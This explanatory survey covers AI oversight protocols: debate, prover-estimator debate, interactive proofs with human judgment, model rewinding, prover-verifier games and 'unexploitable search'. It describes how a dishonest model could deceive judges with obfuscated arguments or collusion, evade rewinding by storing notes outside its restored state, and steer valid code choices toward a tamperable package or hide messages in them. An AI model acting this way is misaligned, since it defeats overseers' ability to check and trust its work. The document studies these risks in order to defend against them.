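Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a debate can narrow a large dispute. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 are prime. The answer is 172, but Alice says 173 because she wrongly counts 1,001, which is 7 × 11 × 13, as prime.

In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her previous one. Bob then picks the half where he thinks her count is wrong.

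| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 896 to 1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 960 to 1,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 992 to 1,023 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 992 to 1,007 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1,000 to 1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,000 to 1,003 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1,000 to 1,001 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

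The judge now tests whether 1,001 is prime, finds that it isn't, and rules for Bob. This takes ten additions and one primality test, while checking the whole range would take 1,024 tests. Doubling the range adds only one round. If Alice had said 172 and given the true count each time, she would have won whichever halves Bob chose.

A debate about a long document can narrow in the same way. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof of thousands of pages in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until only a single inference is in dispute. The judge may be able to check its logic without knowing what all the words mean. Alice can't keep raising new objections, because she has committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect this example to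 leave readers uneasy, since a debater might include a step that only looks logical.

### DEBATE = PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. To find out how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

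If Alice makes one statement x about a question q and H checks it, she can win when

∃x H(q, x)

which means that some statement x makes H accept. If Bob may reply with y, she can win when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that some statement makes H accept whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "there is" for Alice or "for every" for Bob. A proof tree in a game has the same structure, with one good move for one side and every reply for the other.

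If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Debate can't decide any other problems, because a program with that much memory could search the whole debate tree one path at a time. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

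The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

The judge can decide a debate by reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version called cross-examination, in which Alice writes out the result of every step in a calculation and Bob points to one that is wrong. If the calculation has s steps and each combines two bits, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits: log₂ s for the location of the step, and one each for its claimed result and its two inputs. For a calculation of about a million steps, that is 23 bits.

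### One path in place of every reply

In game solving, a poor guide wastes time but can't change the answer. In debate, it can change the verdict.

In the four-leaf tree from the first section, move A leads to scores of 3 and 5, move B leads to 2 and 9, and the root is worth 3. Suppose Alice claims that the first player can get at least 4, and plays B. If Bob chooses the reply worth 2, the judge sees that Alice is wrong. If he chooses the reply worth 9, the judge sees only the 9 and accepts her false claim. Alpha-beta would have examined both replies before accepting the claim, so trying the 9 first would only have made the search longer.

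Bob can make the same mistake with the prime numbers. If he even once picks a half that Alice has counted correctly, the debate ends at a number she has classified correctly, and the judge accepts her wrong total of 173 despite doing every addition and the final test correctly. If Bob chose halves at random, he would reach 1,001, the number she misclassified, in only one debate out of 1,024.

A debate transcript is therefore much weaker evidence than a proof tree. It doesn't show that Alice could have answered Bob's other possible replies, so the judge has to assume that Bob would have used a better one if it existed. If Bob can't or won't find it, the result can be false, so the judge has to trust Bob's skill and motivation without trusting anything he says.

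Irving and colleagues recognise that Alice may get away with lies if she is much stronger than Bob. They suggest using the same model for both sides, which makes the debaters equally strong but may also give them the same blind spots. Once training has made both models honest, they may also forget how to expose lies, and then one of them can start lying again and win. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

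Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt in *How to Avoid Debate* that we can count on having two equally able models, one of them truthful. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that debate assumes the judge has a powerful AI model on their side. Both groups have developed protocols that use only one untrusted prover.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Real models have limited computing power, so an honest debater may lose if refuting a lie takes much more work than telling it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can beat a liar with unlimited computing power while using only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem.

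Their protocols treat human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers that anyone can query but nobody can inspect. Suppose a researcher asks a model to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgment. During the debate, the models predict what people would say about each study. Real people judge only the step that the models dispute.

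If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgments would stay constant however long the task was. For example, people checking a contract would read a fixed number of sentences whether it had ten pages or a thousand.

Since people disagree, Alice gives a probability for each judgment. She might say a person would have a 75 per cent chance of finding a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

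The number of raters needed depends on how much small errors in these probabilities can affect the final result. If changing every probability by at most δ can change the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the protocol needs a number of judgments proportional to K². That number doesn't depend directly on the length of the task, but even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Those constants come from a worst-case proof, so a practical version might need far fewer answers.

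The theorem allows for errors by the judge that come from random disagreement, but not for errors on questions that most people get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how a debate could work if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

After training, no person takes part. The system trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects, so a flaw that Bob misses goes straight through.

The protocols also require Alice to write out an argument that people could check in full, even though nobody will check all of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this may be impossible, because a computation that is short for an AI can become far too long to write out if every step has to make sense to a person. The debaters would then have to expand only the disputed parts, as Alice and Bob did with the prime numbers, but this gives a dishonest debater a new way to win.

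### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges, and fixes for several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters made a vague statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To stop this, the rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

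They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can say which step is wrong.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. One of these statements is false, but Bob would need to find the factor to know which. He can only guess, and Alice splits the range he picks in the same way. After 30 rounds, his range would still contain the factor in only about one debate in a billion.

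A judge could learn to distrust arguments about factoring, so Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in practice. They were more worried by the physics debates, where a dishonest debater could build such arguments for every question they studied. The debater picks a claim that would be true if the false answer were right and otherwise has about a 50 per cent chance of being true. The debater then argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, and repeats the process to defend the claim. Some steps in the finished argument are false, but even the debater doesn't know which ones.

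An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. Suppose each of two arguments has 1,000 steps and fails if any step is wrong. Every step in the honest argument is true, and the dishonest one has a single false step. In both debates, the opponent says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't point to one. A judge who checks ten random steps of the dishonest argument has a 1 per cent chance of finding the false step.

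If the judge rejects such arguments, honest debaters lose, and if the judge accepts them, dishonest debaters win. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments of either kind.

### Prover-estimator debate

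Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. Instead of finding the false step, he estimates how likely each step is to be true. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns more if Bob thinks her answer is likely.
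2. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He may also say how they are connected, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. Alice picks a subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. Alice breaks this subclaim down too, and Bob gives new probabilities. If they imply a different probability for the subclaim than the one he gave before, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she predicted the opposite.
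6. They repeat this until the subclaim is simple enough for the human judge. The judge's answer then takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

Suppose Alice's argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 0.9 chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. Alice's conclusion therefore has no chance of being right, and she loses the reward for her opening answer.

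To win something back, she has to show that one of Bob's numbers is wrong. Say she picks a subclaim, calls 0.9 too low, and the judge rules on it immediately. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If she calls the number too high, the average is also 0. She can't gain from a flaw she can't locate, even if Bob can't locate it either.

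Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average gain from his errors to a small amount. The number of times Bob's strategy queries Alice's doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are. But their method for constructing Bob's strategy requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find a good strategy some other way.

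### The stability condition

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can give each a 0.9 chance of being true and insist that one of them is false. Alice can object that any of these numbers is too low, but she gains only 0.1. With 1,000 subclaims, he could give each a 0.999 chance and lose only 0.001 for rejecting the true conclusion.

The guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if her argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being judged wrongly. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most ρε of changing. An argument that depends on all 1,000 of its steps has a ρ of 1,000.

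Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can do much better. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. To turn this majority into a tie, Bob has to reverse two of the eight. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he has to give each of the eight a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, a large error that Alice can exploit. Here ρ is 4, and would still be 4 if 800 of 1,200 studies favoured the drug.

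Stability also determines how much training the models need. If each round has q subclaims and Bob guesses where the flaw is, catching it takes about q^d debates of d rounds each. The new protocol needs about ρ^d. With twelve subclaims, three rounds and a ρ of 4, that is 64 debates instead of 1,728. But the proof's limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 69 billion for twelve subclaims, so Alice can use only a few subclaims in each round.

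The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are true, sacrificing completeness to protect soundness. Mathematical proofs are a typical example of unstable arguments, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of a debate.

The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a debate about a particular question can still reward the wrong answer. Nobody knows how many important problems have stable arguments. The protocol also doesn't solve the problem of judges who make systematic mistakes, or of debaters who hide information in their choice of subclaims. An early version of the theory defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. The three researchers who found and fixed the error are now co-authors.

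In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with this protocol on questions about long reading passages. They used copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator, and larger AI models as the judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover barely changed during training, and its average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate with a three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. An eight-billion-parameter model trained for four days without clear improvement.

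Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this kind of training can teach. But their models were weak, the debates were shallow, and none of the tests used deliberately obfuscated arguments. These models didn't learn to play the game, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen with models that did.

### Experiments with weak judges

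Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network to recognise a digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, two programs saw the whole image, and each committed to a digit, one correct and one wrong. They took turns revealing pixels, three each, and the network chose between their answers. It chose the correct digit for 88.9 per cent of the images, even though the program with the wrong digit could use whichever one worked best. With four pixels instead of six, the network was right 48.2 per cent of the time with random pixels and 85.2 per cent with debate.

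When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest side won only 74.4 per cent of debates with six pixels and 59.7 per cent of those with four. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, and they had full access to the judge when searching for moves. The experiment therefore shows what near-perfect play can achieve when the evidence is always genuine.

Later experiments used language. Many compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes in consultancy came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study in which judges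 agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate with them.

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because its judges hear only one side. Double consultancy is a stricter test, since the judge reads separate arguments for both answers but the models don't respond to each other. *Confirmation bias* notes that this was the strongest baseline in one of the earlier studies. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that the earlier comparisons with consultancy were incorrect because they relied on the judge's accuracy. It proposes measuring how strongly each protocol rewards a model for telling the truth instead of lying.

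The gap in strength between debaters and judge also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* measured this gap across many models in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. It compared debate with three other tests of oversight, such as spotting a backdoor hidden in code. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method did worse as the overseen model grew stronger.

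More turns of debate may make up for some of a judge's weakness. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models using verdicts from an AI judge. The judge saw Alice's answer alone, her answer and Bob's criticism, or those two plus Alice's reply. With a deliberately weakened judge, each extra turn kept the verdicts more reliable during training and made the trained model more accurate. With all three turns, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and two turns. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the third turn made no difference.

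Most of these experiments use AI judges because people's time is expensive, but people may respond to debates differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested both with the same debater model and found that only the people corrected their judgments. It also measured what each judge knew about the topic beforehand, to compare judges with different gaps in ability. The result matters for training because Irving and colleagues proposed that a model trained to predict human verdicts should judge most debates. They assumed that this model could be weaker than the debaters, since judging should be easier than debating. But if it is easier to mislead than the people it stands in for, the debaters will learn to win with arguments that would not have persuaded a person.

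## One untrusted prover: random checks in place of an opponent

Debate works only if one of the two models argues for the truth and can find the flaw in the other's case. An interactive proof needs no second model. An untrusted prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks it random questions and checks whether the answers are consistent. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, while a dishonest one has only a small chance of getting a false claim accepted, however much computing power it has.

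### How random questions expose a false total

Suppose two numbers, a and b, describe a scientific study. The number a is 1 if the study is recent and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the study is large and 0 otherwise. A prover claims that three of the four combinations satisfy the rule "recent or large". The verifier could easily check all four, but a rule with 30 such numbers would have more than a billion combinations.

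The two sides first replace the rule with a polynomial:

P(a, b) = a + b − ab

P is 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it doesn't. Unlike the rule, it also has a value when a is 5. The claim is now that the four values of P add up to 3.

1. The prover adds up P over both values of b and sends the result, P(a, 0) + P(a, 1) = a + 1.
2. The verifier sets a to 0 and then to 1, and checks that the results add up to the claimed total: 1 + 2 = 3.
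3. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 5. The prover's formula gives 6, so the prover now has to show that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = 6.

This new claim has one fewer variable. The prover and verifier repeat the steps for each remaining variable, and at the end the verifier itself computes P at the random point.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 4. The true formula, a + 1, would fail step 2, so the prover sends 2a + 1, which passes because 1 + 3 = 4. At a = 5 this formula gives 11, but the true sum is 6, so the prover has another false claim to defend. The two formulas agree only at a = 0, so if the verifier picks at random from a million numbers, the prover has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping in this round. A rule with 30 variables takes 30 rounds.

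In 1992 Shamir used polynomials in this way to show that a single prover can establish the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate can decide with two provers.

### Why human judgment breaks the method

Suppose we replace the rule "recent or large" with a person's answer to the question "Would you trust a study like this?" A person can judge a study that is recent but small, but not one for which a is 5, so the verifier can't carry out its last step.

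A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. The theorem that debate can decide everything in PSPACE relativizes, because the judge only has to ask the oracle meaningful questions, but Shamir's theorem does not. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute argues, in a passage that Chen and colleagues quote, that an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. We can ask people questions, but we can't write their judgment as a formula and extend it to inputs other than 0 and 1, such as 5. The team offers this as a rule of thumb, and a result that relativizes may still fail in practice, for example because people judge badly.

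In these protocols the verifier is a program, and people only answer the questions it passes to them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also treats the verifier as an algorithm, and notes that a person in that role would need a separate formal model.

### When one answer decides everything

No interactive proof can fill this gap completely. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) considers computations that consult a random oracle, whose answers have no pattern. It proves that no protocol covers all such computations while letting the verifier ask the oracle far fewer questions than the computation does. This holds even if the prover and verifier can exchange many messages, and even if the protocol only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

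Suppose a computation uses the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions to determine whether the number of yeses is even. One false answer changes the result. The verifier can't detect the false answer from the other 999, so it can catch the lie only by asking the oracle that exact question. If it checks 90 answers at random, it has a 9 per cent chance of catching the lie. For a 99 per cent chance, it has to check 990.

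### Ninety random checks

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues found a way around this for computations they call ε-robust, meaning that the output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A prover therefore has to lie about more than that fraction to pass off a false output.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the computation asks 1,000 questions. A false output then requires more than 50 false answers. The verifier picks 90 of the prover's answers at random and puts the same questions to people. Each check has a chance of at most 0.95 of landing on a true answer, so the chance of missing every lie is at most

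0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 per cent. Ninety checks would also be enough for a million questions, because the number depends only on ε. With ε at 0.01, the verifier would need about 460.

Spot checks of the checkers proof could easily miss a single planted error. Here too, the prover can choose where to lie, but it has to lie in so many places that a random sample will probably include one.

The verifier must also check that the prover's answers, if true, lead to the claimed output. Because the answers are now just data, this check is an ordinary computation that the classical methods can handle.

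Chen and colleagues describe one other case in which the computation doesn't have to be robust. If the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial, a single question at a random point is enough. This applies to a database, which can be put into this form, but not to human judgment.

### Binding the prover to its answers

These odds depend on the prover fixing its answers before the verifier chooses which to check. Otherwise the prover could wait to see which 90 questions were chosen, answer those truthfully and lie only on the other 910.

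One of the protocols by Chen and colleagues prevents this with a hash tree. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and finding two inputs that give the same string should be infeasible. The prover hashes each question with its answer, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single string, the root, is left. It sends the root first. When the verifier asks to see an answer, the prover sends it with the other hashes needed to recompute the root, about ten for 1,000 answers. If the prover has changed the answer, the recomputed root won't match the one it sent.

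This protects only against provers that can't break the hash function. Another version uses checksums and works even against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's work then grows with the size of the computation. The verifier also has to ask more questions if they come in stages. For example, reviewers may ask whether a study is relevant and, only if it is, whether it has a serious flaw. A false answer in the first stage changes which questions belong in the second stage. The checksums stop the prover from switching between sets of first-stage answers to suit the verifier's choices.

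### Rewinding the model

An overseer who runs the prover's machine has a simpler way to bind it. In October 2026 Guan and colleagues published a protocol that saves the state of an AI model and restores it between questions:

1. The model computes all its answers and a record of the whole computation, but doesn't send them.
2. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model's state.
3. The verifier asks for one item from the record.
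4. The verifier restores the snapshot and asks for a different item, and repeats this as often as it needs to.

After each restoration, the model has no trace of earlier questions, so its reply can depend only on the item requested. Its possible replies therefore form a fixed record, as if it had written them all down in advance. This is similar to questioning 90 copies of the model in separate rooms.

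The record also contains the steps of the ordinary computation, where one false step could change the output and random checks could easily miss it. The prover therefore writes the record in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in a large share of their symbols. With some algebraic tests, the verifier can then detect an invalid record by reading a small part of it. The code can't replace robustness, because the prover can encode a false human judgment as easily as a true one, and the verifier can tell them apart only by asking a person.

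This protocol uses no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage now that AI is bringing cryptographic assumptions under closer scrutiny.

### About 76 questions in place of 67 million

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, the handwritten digits used in the first debate experiment. Their oracle, like the judge in that experiment, was a classifier that used only six pixels at a time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image, called views, and determined whether more than half of its guesses matched a given digit. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

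The typical computation could tolerate about 30 per cent wrong answers, so the verifier needed only about 76 questions to cut the chance of accepting a false output to below one in a trillion.

| Views in the computation | Questions the verifier asked | Verifier's time, as a multiple of direct computation | Prover's time, as a multiple of direct computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
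| 65,536 | 76 | 46.2 | 117 |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 1.17 | 60.9 |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 0.39 | 59.2 |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 | 58.8 |

Checking became faster than computing only at about seven million views, because the team had calculated the classifier's guesses in advance and could look each one up in less than a billionth of a second. The threshold would be far lower with a slow oracle. If a person needed a minute for each judgment, 256 judgments would take more than four hours and the verifier's 76 would take an hour and a quarter.

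The test shows how much work the protocol takes, but not that it is useful for this task. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover, from about as many random views. The protocol becomes necessary when the computation does more with the answers than take a majority, or uses them to choose later questions. The team had also selected images for which the computation was robust.

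The guarantee fails if the model can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. An AI agent that can write to a file, post to a website or send a message to another program could leave itself a list of earlier questions. The restored state must also include the source of any random numbers the model uses. The theory treats saving and restoring as free, but the machine has to copy the model's state each time the protocol restores it, which is before every question.

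### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every one of their answers isn't worth much. The assumption is plausible for questions about averages and majorities. If 600 of 1,000 reviewers prefer one design, 100 of them would have to change their answers to remove the majority, but if only 510 prefer it, ten are enough.

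The verifier doesn't know in advance how close the vote is, but it can require the prover to make a stronger claim, for example that at least 550 reviewers prefer the design. If a majority actually prefers the other design, the prover has to lie about at least 51 answers.

Many safety questions are different because a single flaw can decide the answer. For example, one flawed function can make a program with 1,000 functions insecure. If the prover lies only about that function, 90 random checks miss the lie 91 per cent of the time. The restriction to stable arguments in prover-estimator debate excludes the same kind of case. For code, a formal proof works better, if someone can write the specification.

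The assumption also excludes the example that Chen and colleagues use to introduce the problem, a long legal contract whose passages must all be correct. If one passage in 1,000 is bad, a single lie changes the verdict. Random checks can distinguish a good contract from one with more than 5 per cent bad passages, but a client could lose a lawsuit over one clause. In Guan and colleagues' example, the task is to find out which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of records, and one email might settle the matter.

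Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps against people's random mistakes but wouldn't fix the contract. If five people judge each passage, the prover can hide the bad passage by lying about three answers out of 5,000, or 0.06 per cent. With more people per passage, the fraction stays close to 0.05 per cent, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number of lies required. Chen and colleagues leave open which tasks redundancy can make robust.

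An honest prover may also fail the test. The protocols assume that it can get every answer from the oracle, but a model that saves people's time would have to predict most of their judgments. The verifier rejects the output if even one of the answers it checks is wrong. A model that predicts 98 per cent of answers correctly would have only about a 16 per cent chance of passing 90 checks, even though a computation that tolerates 5 per cent errors would still give the right output. A verifier could allow some mismatches, but it would then need roughly 800 checks to reliably distinguish a 2 per cent error rate from a 5 per cent one. The theory also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people don't always do so.

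Finally, the verifier needs a full description of the computation, including every question it would ask a person. Nobody can write this description for a task that people don't know how to do themselves. Chen and colleagues list such tasks as an open problem.

### Signed answers and confidential data

Sometimes the verifier isn't allowed to see the data behind an answer. An employer may need to know that an AI system has correctly assessed whether an employee is fit to work at heights, without reading the employee's medical records. A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that such proofs can't exist for every computation that consults an oracle, even if verification may take much longer than the computation.

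To illustrate their argument, suppose a drug company claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test but keeps its structure secret. The laboratory is the oracle, and nobody can request a test without revealing the structure. If a verifier accepts the claim without testing the molecule, a dishonest company could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it had passed, and otherwise act exactly as an honest company would. The verifier would see nothing unusual and would accept. To catch this, the verifier has to test the molecule, and so it learns the structure. The impossibility extends to debate, even if only the honest side has the secret.

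The problem disappears if the oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer. Anyone can check a signature without consulting the oracle, so the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed answers to all the questions and that they support its claim. The verifier needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation, and its work can take much less time than the computation. But it has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret.

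Signing answers that come from human judgment gives up most of the saved effort, because people would have to answer and sign every question in the computation, while random checks would require them to answer only a sample. Signatures are more practical for databases and classifiers, where trusted hardware can sign millions of answers.

### Training models to give checkable answers

A protocol is useful only if a model can act as the prover. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed training self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 answers 53 and adds that 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, 53, so no larger number can divide both.

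Chen and colleagues describe the approach as having the same soundness as any interactive proof, but completeness only on average over typical questions. A badly trained model may fail to prove a correct answer, but bad training does not raise its chance of getting a wrong one accepted. The method works only for problems that already have an interactive proof.

For other problems, researchers can train the verifier too. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts its learned verifiers with the hand-written ones that self-proving models rely on. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applied the idea to mathematics problems, with a larger GPT-4-family model as the prover and a smaller one as the verifier. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier to recognise correct solutions, then trained the prover in two roles. The helpful prover had to write correct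 solutions that the verifier would accept, and the sneaky prover had to write wrong ones that it would accept. In one version, the prover's reward was the verifier's score if the solution's correctness matched the role, and minus that score if it didn't.

After this training, people with little time to check a solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately and the sneaky prover's work less accurately. The same training that makes honest solutions easier to check can therefore produce a model that is better at fooling people.

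A learned verifier belongs to the trusted part of the system, but no theorem guarantees that it is sound. The sneaky prover searches for its mistakes, and training can correct the ones it finds, but a stronger prover may find others. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies when a verifier can meet a stricter standard: on most problems, it must reject every false chain of reasoning, including kinds absent from its training, though it may also reject some correct ones. This guarantee holds for any argument the prover chooses, but it assumes that the problems come from the same source as those in training. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) instead lets the verifier keep learning from an oracle's feedback while the models it checks adapt to it, so the oracle must remain available after the initial training.

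## What a guide can still influence when every result is checked

Even a perfect verifier checks only the answers it is given. When the task is to solve a game, the guide's influence over those answers affects little besides the amount of computation. Checkers has one game-theoretic value, so any valid proof would have given the same result. But a request for code or research advice has many acceptable answers, and the model that searches for them also determines which one the user gets.

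*Unexploitable search* (2025), by Hilton, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), considers tasks where no single bad answer would be a catastrophe. A misaligned model could do well on every such task and still use its choices to pursue a goal of its own. The paper calls this the exploitable search problem.

### Ten components that pass every test

Suppose a company asks a model to write ten components of a program. Each component has four designs that pass all the tests, and one of the four relies on a small outside package. The package works, so a reviewer would accept any component that uses it.

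A model that picked designs at random would use the package in two or three components on average, and the chance of its using the package in all ten would be about one in a million (1 in 4¹⁰). But a model could choose the package every time to gain access to the program later. Whoever controls the package can then tamper with all ten components through a single update. A stricter specification could ban the package, but only if somebody foresaw the danger.

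The choices can also carry a message. Each choice among four designs conveys two bits, so the ten components can hold 20 bits for another copy of the model to read. Hilton and colleagues suggest that a model that can't send much information through its choices will also have difficulty using them for a hidden goal.

Rewarding the model for varied answers might not work, because the model could rename the variables each time and keep using the package. Choosing fairly among all the good answers would solve the problem, but Hilton and colleagues expect this to be computationally infeasible in most cases.

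They also reject a standard trick from computer science, accepting only answers whose hash begins with k zeros. Finding such an answer takes about 2ᵏ attempts, and k might have to be in the thousands to leave no free choice in a long program's names, comments and spacing.

### A game that rewards unpredictable choices

Their proposal is a game between two models, in which one wins whenever the other loses:

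1. Bob secretly picks a classifier, a rule that flags some answers as bad.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If the classifier doesn't flag her answer, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and that the classifier doesn't flag.

If Alice always uses the package, Bob can flag every design that uses it, offer another and win every time. If she uses it 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three designs 10 per cent of the time, Bob can flag everything except one of those three, so she wins only 10 per cent of the time. If she picks all four equally often, she wins 25 per cent of the time whichever design Bob leaves unflagged, which is the most any strategy can guarantee her.

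If computing power is unlimited, Alice therefore chooses at random, with equal probability, among all the answers that score well. This is her strategy at equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nobody has to know her hidden goal. Hilton and colleagues also assume that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score, such as the same code without a subtle flaw. Under this assumption, at least half of Alice's answers are good.

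This is the same fair choice that they consider infeasible to compute directly. They hope to make it easier by limiting Bob to classifiers that a short prompt can describe. A short prompt can describe "uses this package" but not an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing from varying the names. They leave open how well the game works when the players have limited computing power. Bob might also share Alice's goals and avoid the classifiers that would expose her.

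Today's models may not be good at this kind of game. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that alignment training makes models less random. The training also seems to make them easier to beat with a fixed strategy in games that reward unpredictability, such as rock paper scissors.

### The flipped classifier and the human imitator

A commenter on the post objected that Bob can reverse any classifier. Suppose Alice is harmless and would never use the package. Bob can win by flagging every design that doesn't use it and offering the one that does. Alice has to use the package a quarter of the time to protect herself, so the game has made a harmless model worse.

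The authors' side replied that most of Bob's classifiers would have nothing to do with safety, and that a model which always avoids harm should already be close to the equilibrium. That depends on harmful answers being a small share of the good-looking ones. The authors' side also conceded that keeping the total rate of harm low would require a very strong assumption, which probably fails for backdoors in code. A more modest aim is to stop Alice from serving the same hidden goal every time. For the ten components, this would help if an intruder needed the package in all of them, but not if one were enough.

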